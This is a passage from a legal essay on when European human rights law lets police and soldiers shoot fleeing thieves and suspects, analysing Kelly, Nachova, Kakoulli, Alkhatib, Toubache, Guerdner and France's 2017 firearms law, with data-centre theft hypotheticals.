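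The soldiers fired 14 or 15 rounds as the car passed the checkpoint. Kelly died of gunshot wounds, and bullets hit two of the others, one of whom was trying to run away from the car.

Kelly's father, John, sued the Ministry of Defence and lost. The High Court judge, Carswell, found that each soldier genuinely and reasonably believed that the people in the car were terrorists escaping from a checkpoint. He also found that the soldiers had aimed at the driver with powerful rifles, with a high probability of killing or badly injuring him, and had put the passengers at considerable risk. He thought this could be reasonable only if letting the car go was even more dangerous.

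Carswell decided that the shooting was reasonable force "in the prevention of crime", meaning the terrorist attacks that the car's occupants might carry out later. He reasoned that someone so determined to escape was likely to be an active terrorist, and would very probably go on to commit terrorist crimes if he got away. The soldiers had not had time to lay a caltrop, a spiked device that might have stopped the car by puncturing its tyres, so they could either shoot or let it go.

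### From preventing crime to making an arrest

The British government could not use that argument in Strasbourg, so it argued that the soldiers had fired to make a lawful arrest. Its barrister, Brian Kerr, cited Article 5 of the Convention, on liberty, which allows an arrest on suspicion of an offence or to prevent one. He argued that "lawful arrest" in Article 2 covers both.

The Commission seemed sceptical before the hearing. It had sent the parties five questions, asking, among other things, whether it could be "absolutely necessary" to shoot suspected terrorists who were not suspected of any actual or specific act of violence. It also asked whether the soldiers could have radioed other units. Kerr replied that their commander had no direct contact with any unit that might have intercepted the Granada. The Army's armoured Land Rovers could reach only about 40 miles an hour, so they could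 not have caught it.

The day after the hearing, Christine Collins, an official in the Northern Ireland Office, sent ministers a confidential note titled *ECHR: John Kelly v UK* (1993). She described "almost universal gloom" on the government's side beforehand, and wrote that it had taken some strength of character to defend the case rather than try to settle it. But the Commission had rejected the complaint on the day of the hearing. Collins was pleased that the government could now consider the law on lethal force freely, and thought the result was a good sign for the Gibraltar case, which the government later lost.

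The European Commission of Human Rights accepted Carswell's findings of fact because he had heard the witnesses. It noted his finding that the soldiers had fired both to prevent crime and to make an arrest. It held that they had fired to apprehend people whom they reasonably believed to be terrorists, "in order to prevent them carrying out terrorist activities". The shooting therefore fell under the arrest ground, so the Commission saw no need to examine how the British courts had understood "prevention of crime".

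Next, it asked whether the force was strictly proportionate. It accepted that shots at the driver would probably kill or seriously injure him. On the other side, it counted several things:

- the soldiers had little or no warning;
- Kelly's driving had put them and others at considerable risk;
- terrorist killings had become a feature of life in Northern Ireland;
- the people in the car, if they were terrorists, would be free to kill again.

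It found the shooting justified and rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded, meaning that the complaint did not warrant a full examination on the merits.

The Commission excluded crime prevention from the list of permitted aims but then considered it when weighing the arrest. This is defensible in itself, because if a suspect's dangerousness didn't matter, catching a murderer would count for no more than catching a shoplifter. But in *Kelly* the danger depended on two guesses. The soldiers inferred from a stolen car and desperate driving that the occupants were terrorists, and the judge inferred from this that they would probably commit more terrorist crimes. The soldiers' guess was wrong, and the Commission did not examine either guess closely.

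### The father's objection

John Kelly argued that the British courts had failed to protect his son's right to life because they excused the shooting even though there was no actual or specific crime to prevent. He said their reading of "prevention of crime" could include an unspecified crime at some remote time in the future.

Kerr answered with an example. A soldier sees a suspected terrorist at night, in a part of Belfast where the soldier would not expect to find him, putting on a mask and getting ready to attack. The soldier does not know whether the man is going to shoot someone or plant a bomb. Kerr asked whether, if the man runs when challenged, the soldier must let him go merely because he cannot say which crime the man was going to commit.

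Kerr's example answers half of the objection well. The crime need not be specific, because it would be absurd if a soldier had to know which murder he was preventing. But the example does not show that the crime can be remote. The masked man is about to attack, whereas the Granada was heading back towards west Belfast, and nobody suggested that its occupants were on their way to kill someone that night. Kerr himself said that the immediacy of the threat mattered, yet the Commission did not ask when the feared attacks might happen.

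Lawyers had attacked this reasoning before the Commission adopted it, and *Justifying the use of firearms by policemen and soldiers* (1998) cites several of them. In 1988 Anthony Jennings described the idea that someone may be shot because he might otherwise later take part in violence as "an extreme theory of preventive policing". An international lawyers' inquiry led by Kader Asmal had concluded in 1985 that a soldier who killed an innocent civilian need only tell the judge that he honestly and reasonably believed the victim belonged to a paramilitary group, without pointing to any imminent crime. In a case from the 1970s, one appeal judge supposed that there was no such thing as an inactive terrorist, which would make IRA membership alone enough to prove the future danger.

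These criticisms were aimed at the British case law, but they apply equally to the Commission's decision, which adopted Carswell's reasoning about future harm. Sir John Smith, a leading professor of criminal law, criticised the *Kelly* decision itself in the *New Law Journal* in 1994.

The 1998 article also casts doubt on the government's claim in *McCann* that British courts applied their "reasonable" test so strictly that it hardly differed from Article 2. It points out that the only Northern Irish judgment the Court quoted there was a dissent by McGonigal, whose standard was far stricter than the one judges in Northern Ireland usually applied. If that is right, the gap between section 3 and Article 2 was wider than the Court realised.

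The European Court of Human Rights has not overruled *Kelly*. In *Caraher v. the United Kingdom* (dec., 2000), it noted that the Commission had found a shooting at a car going through a roadblock justified. But the Court was discussing whether British forces had a general practice of breaching Article 2, and did not examine the reasoning about future crimes. *Kelly* is also only an admissibility decision by the Commission, which no longer exists, and it predates the Court's rule against shooting non-violent suspects to arrest them, so it is weak support for shooting a thief to prevent crimes he may commit later.

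### If the soldiers had known they were car thieves

If the soldiers had recognised the five youths as joyriders, they could still have arrested them lawfully, at least for the theft and the dangerous driving, so the arrest ground would have been available. But the danger in letting them escape would have been much smaller. The owner might have lost his car, and the youths might have gone joyriding again. The soldiers would have had to show that these risks justified firing 14 or 15 rifle rounds at a car with five people in it.

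The shooting would very probably not have been strictly proportionate. Carswell wrote that he would "find it difficult to accept" that shooting at the driver was reasonable force to arrest him for reckless driving. Kerr, arguing for the government, told the Commission that the judge had not needed to decide the point. But he accepted that lethal force "would be difficult to justify" to arrest a criminal with a history of violence who ignores police signals and drives off, when the police suspect him of another violent crime and believe he will commit more if he gets away. Shooting a car thief who drives away must be harder still to justify.

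At the time of the Belfast shooting, the relevant part of the Army's instructions, known as the Yellow Card, let soldiers fire only at someone who was endangering life or about to do so, and only if there was no other way to prevent the danger. A separate Pink Card for checkpoints prohibited firing at a vehicle merely because it failed to stop. An earlier Yellow Card, from 1972, had instructed soldiers to write down the car's description, registration number and direction of travel instead.

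The soldiers might still have relied on the defence of persons, because Kelly had driven straight at some of them. If the soldier who dived out of the way had fired as the car came at him, or a colleague had fired to save him, it would not have mattered whether the driver was a terrorist or a thief. But this defence applies only while someone is in danger. The soldiers opened fire as the car passed the checkpoint, so a court would have had to decide, perhaps shot by shot, who was still in danger. A car speeding away can endanger other people on the road, but shooting at it can too, because bullets may hit them or the driver may be shot and crash.

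The same point decided another soldier's case a few years later. Private Lee Clegg was one of a patrol that fired at a stolen car in west Belfast in 1990. The trial judge found that he fired his last shot after the car had passed, when nobody was in danger, and convicted him of murder. Clegg had testified that he knew of no reason to fire at that moment. The House of Lords upheld the conviction in 1995, but new evidence then suggested that the car might not have passed when he fired, and a court cleared him of the murder at a retrial in 1999.

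A guard at a data centre could face a similar situation if thieves load servers into a van and ram the gate. Once the van is past everyone and on the road, the guard can justify shooting only on the arrest ground, and he can rely on *Kelly* only if he has good reason to think that the people inside will go on to kill. Someone might make the same claim about stolen model weights. The loss of the servers does not strengthen his case. The car in *Kelly* was stolen, but the government never argued that getting it back could justify a shot.

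## Bulgaria, 1996: shooting unarmed men to arrest them

In *Kelly*, the trial judge and the British government's own barrister both doubted that soldiers could justify shooting a driver merely to arrest him for an ordinary crime. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Case of Nachova and Others v. Bulgaria* (2005). Its Grand Chamber, the panel of 17 judges that decides the leading cases, held that officers may not, in principle, use lethal force to arrest someone they know to be harmless and do not suspect of a violent offence, even if he will otherwise escape. Many thieves fit that description. In 1950 the British delegate Hoare had thought that the power of arrest would cover force against burglars, but under this rule it cannot justify lethal force against them in most cases.

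### Two conscripts in Lesura

Kuncho Angelov and Kiril Petkov, both 21, were conscripts in Bulgaria's Construction Force, a branch of the army that built blocks of flats. In May 1996 they received prison sentences of nine and five months for repeatedly going absent without leave. Both had earlier convictions for theft. On 15 July they walked away from a building site where they were working as prisoners and went to the home of Angelov's grandmother, in the village of Lesura.

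Four days later an anonymous caller told the military police where the two men were. The commanding officer sent four officers with handguns, automatic rifles and bullet-proof vests to arrest them. He told the officers to use whatever means the circumstances required and described the fugitives as "criminally active", a phrase that covered anyone with a previous conviction or under suspicion of an offence. At least two of the officers knew one or both of the men, and one of them, Sergeant N., had arrested Angelov at the same house before.

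The jeep arrived at about one in the afternoon, and the two men broke a window and ran. Sergeant N. drew his pistol but did not fire, and ran round the neighbouring houses to cut them off. Major G., who led the team, followed them with a Kalashnikov. By his own account, he shouted several warnings and fired into the air, at the ground to one side of the men, and finally at their feet from about 20 metres away as they climbed a fence. He said he had no other way to stop them.

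One bullet entered Angelov's buttock and damaged a major blood vessel. Another hit Petkov in the chest from the front. Both men died on the way to hospital, and neither had been armed. A neighbour testified that the other officers had told the major he should not have fired.

Both men were Roma, and the neighbour whose yard they fell in said the major had shouted an ethnic insult at him. The Court also found that Bulgaria had failed to investigate a possible racist motive. Open Society Justice Initiative's *European Court of Human Rights Confirms Racial Discrimination in Landmark Bulgarian Case* (2005) emphasises this part of the ruling.

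### The rule on arrest

Under paragraph 95 of the judgment, an arrest can justify risking someone's life only if the risk is absolutely necessary. The Court held that "in principle there can be no such necessity" when officers know that the person poses no threat to life or limb and do not suspect him of a violent offence, even if they may lose the chance to arrest him.

The European Court of Human Rights therefore held that Article 2 prohibited any potentially lethal force against Angelov and Petkov. It also criticised the major for switching his rifle to automatic fire, which nobody could aim precisely, when he had a handgun. It could not rule out that Petkov had turned round to surrender. But even a single careful pistol shot at a man who was not surrendering would have breached Article 2. This would be true even if the shot were aimed low, since it could still kill. The major said he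 had aimed at the men's feet, but his shots killed both of them.

A lot depends on what officers know about a fleeing thief, and the Court judged this by the information available to them rather than by what Major G. privately thought about the two men. It said the officers "must have been aware" that the fugitives were harmless, and that the major could in any case see that they were unarmed and not behaving threateningly. The vague label "criminally active" did not change this. The Court also said that anyone planning an arrest must at least consider what offence the person committed and how dangerous he is. So police who fail to check a thief's file, or the camera footage of him, can hardly claim afterwards that they did not know he was harmless.

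Police may not know whether a burglar in a dark server hall has a gun. The rule in paragraph 95 does not strictly apply to him, because nobody knows that he is harmless. But the officer still needs good reasons to believe that force is necessary, and the government has to prove that it was justified, as the European Court of Human Rights confirmed in *Affaire Alkhatib et autres c. Grèce* (2024), a case about a coastguard shooting. In *Pârvu v. Romania* (2022), police on a planned operation shot a man in the head after wrongly identifying him as a dangerous fugitive, and the Court found a violation. So uncertainty about whether the burglar is armed probably does not count against him by itself.

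The Court did not define a violent offence, but it mentioned the two conscripts' convictions for theft and then said that they had no record of violence. Theft on its own is therefore not a violent offence for this purpose, and the value of the goods seems unlikely to change that. Robbery presumably is a violent offence, since it involves force or threats against a person. The three men in Newry, who scuffled with two barmen over a pub's takings, might therefore have fallen outside the rule. Burglary is harder to classify, since a burglar may break a door without touching anyone.

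Suppose a thief punches a guard and then runs off empty-handed. He is now suspected of a violent offence, so paragraph 95 no longer protects him automatically, but the general test still protects him. The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which the Court treats as a relevant standard, allow officers to shoot someone to make an arrest only if that person presents a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The fact that he threw one punch would very rarely meet that standard.

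The words "in principle" leave room for exceptions, but the Court gave no example of one. When it applied the rule to Angelov and Petkov in paragraph 107, it left those words out. A government might argue for an exception where the thief has taken something extremely dangerous, such as explosives. If the thief was likely to use them, the government would not need an exception, because he would be a threat to life and the rule would not apply to him.

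One reason for caution about *Nachova* is that nobody argued against the rule before the Grand Chamber, because Bulgaria had accepted the Article 2 findings that a smaller panel of the Court made in 2004. But the Court applied the rule again later in 2005, in a case against Turkey, which did defend its soldier's shots.

### Warnings, and the Bulgarian regulations

The military prosecutors closed the Lesura case because Major G. had followed Regulation 45 of the military police. This unpublished regulation let officers shoot to arrest any serviceman who had committed or was about to commit a "publicly prosecutable offence" and who did not surrender after an oral warning and a shot in the air. Most crimes in Bulgaria, including petty theft, are in that category. The regulation required officers to protect the person's life as far as possible, but did not require them to consider what he had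 done or whether he was dangerous.

The European Court of Human Rights called these rules "fundamentally deficient" and held that they breached Article 2 in themselves, because the state had failed to protect life by law. In *McCann* it had been more forgiving of Gibraltar's "reasonably justifiable" test, which at least required someone to consider the reasons for using force. Under Regulation 45, it was enough that the man kept running. The prosecutors had also applied the regulation to these deaths, and had cleared the major without asking whether he needed to shoot at two men whose offence was going absent without leave.

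Bulgaria's Supreme Court had set a better standard in 1995. It said that officers could not endanger the life or health of an offender who posed only an insignificant danger to the public, or justify harming one who was escaping to a known hiding place. This did not help Bulgaria's case, because the investigators never applied it. A state whose courts have sensible rules on shooting thieves can still breach Article 2 if its police follow different rules.

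In 2000 Bulgaria replaced the regulation with a decree that told officers to consider the offence and the offender's character. The decree still allowed firearms for arrests over any publicly prosecutable offence. The Court did not rule on the decree, but an officer who weighed those factors and then shot a harmless petty thief would still breach the rule in paragraph 95.

The prosecutors had reasoned as if the major's warnings made his shots lawful. The Court expects officers to warn people whenever possible before opening fire, to give them a chance to stop. But a man who does not stop is no more dangerous than he was before the warning, and he may be frightened or may not have heard it. If an officer has no grounds for shooting a man who is carrying off a hard drive, repeated warnings do not create them.

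By comparison, in *Mendy v. France* (2018), whose facts the legal database Lexploria reproduces, a man with a knife was chasing another man through the street. He ignored a warning shot, wounded a police officer's hand and kept chasing the man until an officer shot him dead. The Court found the shooting proportionate. The officers had warned him, as they should, but the justification for the shots was the danger to the man he was chasing.

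Good regulations do not make a shot lawful either. In *Bakan v. Turkey* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a regulation for gendarmes, a police force with military status, that listed every situation in which they could fire and made firearms a last resort, after warning shots. The Court also accepted the French rules in a 2014 case over the death of Joseph Guerdner, whom a gendarme shot while trying to arrest him, but it still ruled against France. According to the extract in Osez vos droits' *CEDH 17 avr. 2014 n° 6878010* (2017), the Court did not accept that the gendarme had legitimate reasons to see Guerdner as a real threat, and noted that the gendarme could have tried to arrest him in other ways.

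### Does the rule reward flight?

A police officer could fairly complain that the rule helps thieves who can outrun the police, because a thief who would go to prison if he surrendered knows that nobody may shoot him if he runs.

The European Court of Human Rights openly accepted this consequence, stating in paragraph 95 that the rule holds even if the chance of an arrest is lost. Its brief reasoning rests on the weight of the right to life and on strict proportionality. When the crime is minor, the right to life clearly outweighs the need for an arrest, since police can try again to arrest a man who gets away but cannot undo his death. The facts in Lesura also made the objection look weak, because the officers had a jeep, it was the middle of the day in a small village, and Angelov had gone back to an address where they had caught him before.

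The rule restricts only force that may kill, so officers can still chase a thief, tackle him, block the road or trace him later. Some thieves will escape anyway, and the Court evidently thinks a state must accept this.

But flight can itself be dangerous, as Judge Wildhaber pointed out in a partial dissent, reproduced by Lexploria, in the Greek car-chase case *Makaratzis*. The driver had broken through several police roadblocks, hit other cars and injured two people before the police opened fire. Wildhaber thought that calling the right to life fundamental did not help much, because "The problem is: whose life?" Paragraph 95 allows for this concern, since someone who drives like that poses a threat to life or limb. It gives much firmer protection to a thief who runs away on foot than to one who drives at people.

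### Guarding a boundary: Cyprus and the Aegean

In *Case of Kakoulli v. Turkey* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights gave guards at a fence or frontier no extra latitude to use lethal force, even if they feel their position is different because an intruder has ignored the signs and crossed a line they have orders to hold.

Petros Kakoulli, a retired fireman, was out collecting snails on 13 October 1996 when he crossed the ceasefire line that divides Cyprus. A Turkish soldier, Private Avşar, said that he ordered Kakoulli to stop, fired one shot into the air and another towards the ground, and then aimed at his legs. Kakoulli was then about 30 metres away, walking back towards the fence. Avşar said he could not have caught him otherwise. The soldiers could have arrested Kakoulli once he was wounded, but several minutes later a last shot killed him.

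Turkey argued that the soldiers were making an arrest and defending "people and property" in the area. The Court answered that only two of Article 2's aims were relevant, the defence of persons and arrest, and dropped the reference to property without discussing it. The omission fits the principle that the list in Article 2 is exhaustive, though it is not a reasoned ruling on property. It also shows that a government gains little by adding property to its defence.

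Turkey also relied on tension along the line, where gunmen had shot two soldiers, one fatally, a month earlier. The Court accepted that the area was not peaceful but said that this did not give soldiers "carte blanche" to fire at people they found suspicious. If armed robbers raided a data centre last month, the police may reasonably be more alert there, but they still need a reason to think a particular intruder is dangerous before shooting.

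According to Turkey, Kakoulli had a bayonet and a garrotte hidden in his boots. His family said the soldiers had planted them. The Court did not need to decide who was right, because he had no visible weapon that could threaten anyone from a distance. It also explained that a warning shot is fired into the air with the gun almost vertical, so that it cannot hit the suspect. Avşar and Major G. both fired into the ground near someone's feet, which does not fit that description.

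The Greek case, *Alkhatib*, began near the island of Pserimos in September 2014, when two coastguards ordered an unmarked speedboat to stop. The driver fled and collided with their inflatable patrol boat two or three times. One coastguard fired seven warning shots and then thirteen at the engine. Fourteen people were on board the speedboat, most of them Syrians hiding in the cabin or lying on the deck. A bullet hit one of them, Belal Tello, in the head, and he died after months in intensive care, according to Verfassungsblog's *Advancing Accountability* (2024).

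The coastguards said they had seen only the driver. The European Court of Human Rights said they had to check for passengers before firing, since smugglers often carried people on that route and neither man had seen the boat stop to let anyone off. It asked whether they had evidence that ruled out passengers beyond reasonable doubt, a severe standard for two men in a damaged boat with a few minutes to decide. The Court agreed that they had to act quickly, but noted that they were on a scheduled patrol and that nobody had assessed the risks of gunfire beforehand.

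A 2004 Greek regulation prohibited shooting to disable a vehicle if a miss or a ricochet was seriously likely to injure a third party. The coastguards had followed confidential rules from 1992 that contained no such safeguard. The government argued that those rules did not let the coastguards break off the chase. The Court held that this could not excuse a breach of Article 2. Police orders never to let a stolen server leave a site would not excuse a breach either.

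Greece could not rely on the defence of persons either. The collisions had knocked one coastguard down and torn the patrol boat's air tube, but a Greek criminal court had found that the tube had separate compartments and would not have deflated. The Court found no proof of a real and immediate risk to the crew's lives. The Press Project's *European Court of Human Rights condemns Greece over deadly Coast Guard shooting* reports that the Court also ruled against Greece in another case, over a coastguard shooting that killed a 17-year-old refugee.

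In *Alkhatib*, the Court asked whether the driver would be a clear and imminent danger if he escaped, a test it took from a French case about burglars in a car. A lawyer for the police could try to distinguish the case from a theft, because the speedboat was already heading back to Turkey and letting it go would have prevented the illegal landing, whereas letting a thief drive off with the servers would complete the theft. But that difference does not meet the Court's test, because the loss of the servers is not a clear and imminent danger of the kind the Court meant.

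## France, 2008: shooting at burglars as they drive away

The test that the European Court of Human Rights applied to the Greek speedboat comes from its cases about cars. One of these, *Toubache c. France* (2018), is a close precedent for cases where thieves drive off with stolen goods. Gendarmes suspected three men of stealing fuel and burgling a shop, and a gendarme shot one of them dead as they drove away. The Court held unanimously that France had breached Article 2.

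The Court could not decide this case on the *Nachova* rule against shooting harmless suspects alone, because the driver had just driven at the gendarme twice. It also had to decide how long that danger could justify shooting, and who could be shot at.

### The chase

On the night of 27 November 2008, the three men stole fuel and burgled a car-wash shop on a retail estate. A gendarmerie patrol scared them off, found their car again at 5.15 in the morning and chased it with lights and siren. One gendarme, identified in the judgment as O.G., fired two rubber balls at the car from a flash-ball gun, but the driver kept going.

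The driver had to stop at the edge of a town, where other gendarmes were dealing with an unrelated road accident. O.G. got out behind the car, pointed his pistol at it and shouted "Halte, gendarmerie!" The driver reversed at full power, and O.G. jumped aside. O.G. ran round to the front, shouted again and tried to shoot at the engine, but his gun jammed. The driver accelerated towards him, and he had to dodge again. As the car pulled away, he got the gun working and fired six shots within three to five seconds.

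The car got away. At 5.50 someone found a body at the fire station in Montataire. It was N.T., who had been sitting in the back of the car and had been shot in the heart. Twenty minutes later the car was found burnt out. It was stolen and had false plates.

### Six shots

Two French investigating judges used a reconstruction to work out the distance of each shot, and then judged the shots separately.

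| Shot | Direction | Distance from the car | The judges' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right front wheel | 2.5 metres | Justified |
| 2 and 3 | Right rear wheel | 3.3 metres | Justified |
| 4 | Rear of the car | 4.6 metres | Justified |
| 5 and 6 | Rear of the car | Over 20 metres | Not justified |

The fifth or sixth shot killed N.T. The judges accepted the first four because O.G. had given warnings, the car had nearly hit him, and shots at the parts of the car he targeted could have stopped it. By the time of the last two, the car was far away, gaining speed and zigzagging in poor light, and the recoil had been lifting the gun. The judges thought these shots had almost no chance of stopping the car and were much more likely than the earlier ones to hit someone inside. They found that shots so unlikely to stop the car were not absolutely necessary, however dangerously the driver had behaved.

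Distance mattered so much partly because it changed the angle of the gun. A standing man three metres away has to point his pistol steeply downwards to hit a tyre, so a near miss will often go into the road. At 20 metres he has to hold it almost level, and a shot that goes slightly high enters the car. The reconstruction put the barrel at one degree from the horizontal for the late shot it measured. At that angle a bullet drops only about 35 centimetres over 20 metres, too little to reach a tyre from chest height.

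The judges sent O.G. to trial for negligent homicide, but the prosecution appealed. In July 2013 the appeal court in Amiens decided he was not criminally responsible. It reasoned that everything else had failed, so he could legitimately conclude that only gunfire would stop the car. It held that ordinary self-defence did not apply to a uniformed gendarme on duty, but that a separate rule for acts the law authorises covered him.

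N.T.'s parents appealed to the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court. They complained that the appeal court had discussed necessity only in general terms, without explaining how a shot from over 20 metres at a departing car could be necessary, and had not addressed proportionality. They had a good point, because a reason for opening fire does not automatically justify the sixth shot. The Cour de cassation rejected their appeal in 2014.

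### The ruling in Strasbourg

Before the European Court of Human Rights, the French government relied on both the arrest ground and the defence of persons. It argued that the men's behaviour during the chase showed how determined they were to escape, and therefore how dangerous they were. They had nearly hit O.G. twice and endangered other road users, and sirens, warnings and rubber balls had not stopped them. The government added that O.G. had only seconds to act, aimed low, and stopped firing once the car was too far away.

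The parents answered that the government was treating three people as a single "entity" with one will. Their son had not been driving.

The Court accepted that O.G. was trying to make a lawful arrest, but found that by firing repeatedly at the car he ran a high risk of killing someone in it, especially with the last shots. He knew that three people were in the car, and he had told investigators that beyond a certain distance, shots at a vehicle become less useful and less accurate and can injure someone nearby.

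The Court then asked what danger could justify that risk. It noted in paragraph 46 that the gendarmes had chased the car over offences against property, not against people. Nobody claimed that the men were armed or that the gendarmes could have suspected a terrorist attack. The Court did not ask what the fuel or the contents of the shop were worth, which supports the view that the price of stolen servers would make no difference either.

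The Court's statement that the men were not suspected of any violent offence is hard to defend, because the driver had just accelerated at a gendarme, which surely counts as one. The Court seems to have considered only why the chase began. In the next paragraph of the judgment, however, it accepted that the driver had shown contempt for O.G.'s life and was dangerous. It held that this did not necessarily make the passengers dangerous too, because only the driver was responsible for those manoeuvres. N.T. was a burglary suspect, so the ruling implies that taking part in a theft does not make someone answerable for everything the getaway driver does.

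The Court also found that the danger to O.G. and his colleagues had passed by the time he managed to fire. The government had not shown that the car was endangering anyone else on the road. So the Court did not accept that O.G. honestly believed someone's life was at risk when he fired the fatal shot.

Finally, the Court held that there was no urgent need to stop the car, even though the thieves were getting away and, as it turned out, somebody burned the car within the hour. The Court credited the gendarmes with trying other methods first, and recognised that they had not planned the operation and had to react to events.

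If the bullet had killed the driver instead, the Court could not have relied on the difference between driver and passenger. The *Nachova* rule would also not have covered the driver, since the gendarmes had good reason to suspect him of violence. The case would have been closer, but France would probably still have lost over the last two shots, because the danger had passed and those shots were unlikely to stop the car.

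The Court's view of the first four shots is less clear. It found a breach only over N.T.'s death, which none of those shots caused. The investigating judges had accepted them partly because the car had nearly hit O.G., but the Court wrote that the threat to his life was already over when he opened fire, which casts doubt on all six shots. However, a shot at a tyre from three metres is much less likely to kill a passenger than one from 20 metres, so it needs less justification. Police who fire at the wheels of a thief's van at close range therefore cannot safely rely on *Toubache*, though the judgment does not clearly rule out such shots.

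The Court awarded N.T.'s parents €30,000 each for their suffering, and €9,784 for costs. They had asked for €40,000 each, plus €108,000 because the mother's depression had forced her to give up work. The Court rejected the €108,000 claim because it saw no direct causal link to the breach. It did not mention the burglary when it set the award, whereas in *McCann* it had refused any damages because the people killed had been planning to bomb Gibraltar.

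### The "very clear and imminent danger" test

The Court had taken its test for firing at vehicles from *Juozaitienė and Bikulčius v. Lithuania* (2008). One night in July 1998, someone in Kaunas reported a car breaking traffic rules. Police chased the car at up to 140 kilometres an hour while its drunk driver tried to push their cars off the road. An officer fired two warning shots, and the driver sped up.

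The driver then hit a fence and stopped. He reversed into a police car, and when officers got out and ran towards him, he turned and, by the police account, hit one of them. That officer, who had only scratches and bruises, fired a shot that damaged the radiator. As the car drove off, he and a colleague fired 11 more shots at it from about 11 to 27 metres away. Two of the colleague's bullets hit the two passengers in the back, killing both. The driver survived and went to prison for resisting the police.

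The European Court of Human Rights held in paragraph 78 that such a high risk to life is justifiable only as a last resort, to avert "the very clear and imminent danger" that the driver would pose if he escaped. To decide whether there was such a danger, it considered his offence and the threat he represented.

This test depends on what the driver is likely to do next. An officer who has just jumped out of the way of a car may have good grounds to arrest the driver for attacking him, but those grounds do not show that the driver will hurt someone in the next few minutes. The danger also has to be clear, and in Kaunas the government could not show that it was. It described the streets as bustling, but the investigators had never established whether anyone was about at midnight and had found no eyewitnesses to the chase. The Court held this uncertainty against the state.

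The damaged radiator also weakened the government's case. The officer who had hit it knew that the car was leaking coolant and would soon have to stop. This gave the officers another way to catch the driver, so they had less need to keep shooting. The Court thought the officers had acted impulsively and without the caution it expects of professionals, and found a breach of Article 2.

The officer who fired the fatal shots said he thought he had seen a passenger with a weapon, and that he fired only after hearing a shot, which in fact came from his colleague. Searchers found no weapon in the car. If he honestly believed, for good reasons, that someone inside was shooting at the police, his use of force might have been justified under *McCann*. The Court did not discuss whether his belief was reasonable, and used his account only as evidence that he knew the driver was not alone.

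The test is hard to reconcile with the Commission's decision in *Kelly*. The soldiers in Belfast thought the people in the stolen car were terrorists who might kill again at some unspecified time. That danger was serious, but neither very clear nor imminent. In the Lithuanian case, the Court distinguished earlier cases in which police or soldiers shot at suspected terrorists in a general climate of insecurity. It may therefore still allow more force in such cases, but police who shoot at ordinary thieves could not rely on that exception.

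National authorities can apply the same reasoning themselves. A finding quoted in another Lithuanian case, *Leparskienė v. Lithuania* (published by lagen.nu), faulted an officer for firing at a car that was about 40 metres away and speeding off, when nobody was in danger. He had not properly considered who was driving or whether there were passengers. The finding accepted that he had aimed at the tyres, but this did not excuse him.

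### A robbery suspect in handcuffs

The men in Toubache's case were suspected of a minor crime, but the driver had behaved dangerously. Joseph Guerdner's situation was nearly the opposite. According to *Guerdner et autres c. France* (2014), gendarmes had arrested him over an armed robbery by a gang that had also abducted and confined someone. He had a history of theft and violence, and the gendarmes found a .45 calibre pistol in his car.

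The gendarmes held Guerdner at their barracks in Draguignan with his wrists cuffed and another handcuff on one ankle to make walking harder. On the second evening, a gendarme took him to a stairwell window to smoke. The light went out, and while the gendarme was looking for the switch, Guerdner jumped from the window, 4.6 metres above the ground. The gendarme fired seven shots, and one of the last three killed him. A jury acquitted the gendarme.

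The gendarme's colleagues argued that Guerdner might have taken a hostage in the barracks, where families lived, or at the religious school next door. The European Court of Human Rights agreed with a French appeal court that this risk was largely theoretical. Guerdner was unarmed and shackled, and there was no sign of an accomplice. The gendarme could have run down the stairs in under 14 seconds, and many colleagues were nearby. The Court concluded that Article 2 prohibited any potentially lethal force against him, even if he might escape.

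A thief's violent record, or even strong evidence that he took part in an armed robbery, does not in itself allow an officer to shoot him as he runs away. Such facts make shooting him lawful only if they help to show that he is dangerous at that moment. They are also reasons to guard him carefully, and the Court said the gendarmes should have been more vigilant.

The Court did not fault France's rules. The law then in force let gendarmes shoot an escaping person who posed no real threat and fire at any vehicle that ignored an order to stop, but official instructions and the Cour de cassation had narrowed these powers by requiring absolute necessity. A 2009 instruction gave gendarmes a memory aid, JARME, for five questions to ask before firing, which covered the legal basis, the opponent, whether shooting was the last resort, the threat and the surroundings.

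In 2008 the Cour de cassation applied the narrower reading to a car chase and let a gendarme's trial for a fatal shooting go ahead. He had fired several times at a fleeing vehicle after a dangerous pursuit, but the lower court found that, given the terrain and the information available, the vehicle could have been intercepted further on. Six years later the Cour de cassation upheld the decision to clear O.G. The French rules as written were strict enough in both cases, so the outcome for O.G. depended on how closely the judges examined his last two shots.

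### Defending "the places they occupy"

France rewrote its rules in the Journal officiel's *Loi no 2017-258 du 28 février 2017 relative à la sécurité publique* (2017). The law added Article L. 435-1 to the internal security code and gave police and gendarmes a common set of rules on firearms. Officers must be in uniform or wear visible insignia, and may fire only in cases of absolute necessity and in a strictly proportionate way. Subject to those conditions, the article lists five situations:

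1. someone is attacking the officers or other people, or armed persons are threatening them;
2. after two spoken warnings, the officers cannot otherwise defend the places they occupy or the people in their care;
3. after two warnings, they cannot otherwise stop someone who is escaping and is likely to endanger life or limb while doing so;
4. they cannot otherwise stop a vehicle whose driver has ignored an order to stop and whose occupants are likely to endanger life or limb as they flee;
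5. they need to prevent someone who has just killed or tried to kill from doing so again shortly afterwards.

The second situation comes closest to a defence of property. It mentions places, which are not on Article 2's list, and unlike the third and fourth, it does not explicitly require a danger to life. The older rule for gendarmes was wider, since it covered the ground they occupied and the posts entrusted to them, and did not require two warnings.

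Suppose thieves break into a data centre where police are stationed, and keep loading servers onto a trolley after the officers shout two warnings. The French article does not mention goods, and the thieves want the servers, not the building. A lawyer for the police might still argue that shooting was the only way left to defend the place. Even if removing the servers counted as an attack on the place, the force would have to be absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate. If French courts read those words as Article 2 requires, the force must also serve one of Article 2's own purposes, such as protecting people in the building. When armed men storm the place, the officers can already rely on the first situation in the French article.

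The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on the clause about places in these cases. In *Toubache* it observed that the 2017 law incorporated its principles on necessity and proportionality, but the shooting happened before that law, and nobody had fired to defend a place. The Court also did not comment on a similar clause in the Lithuanian police law in force in 1998, which allowed officers to use firearms during an attack on "a specially protected object". The Court's silence on these clauses, as on Gibraltar's property clause, does not mean that it approved them.

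The clause on vehicles is more of a problem in practice. It requires that the "occupants" be likely to endanger someone, while the Court in *Toubache* considered the passengers separately from the driver. "Likely" is also a lower standard than "very clear and imminent". A French judge could resolve both differences by applying the condition of absolute necessity strictly, but an officer who learned only the fourth rule might think it allowed O.G.'s last two shots.

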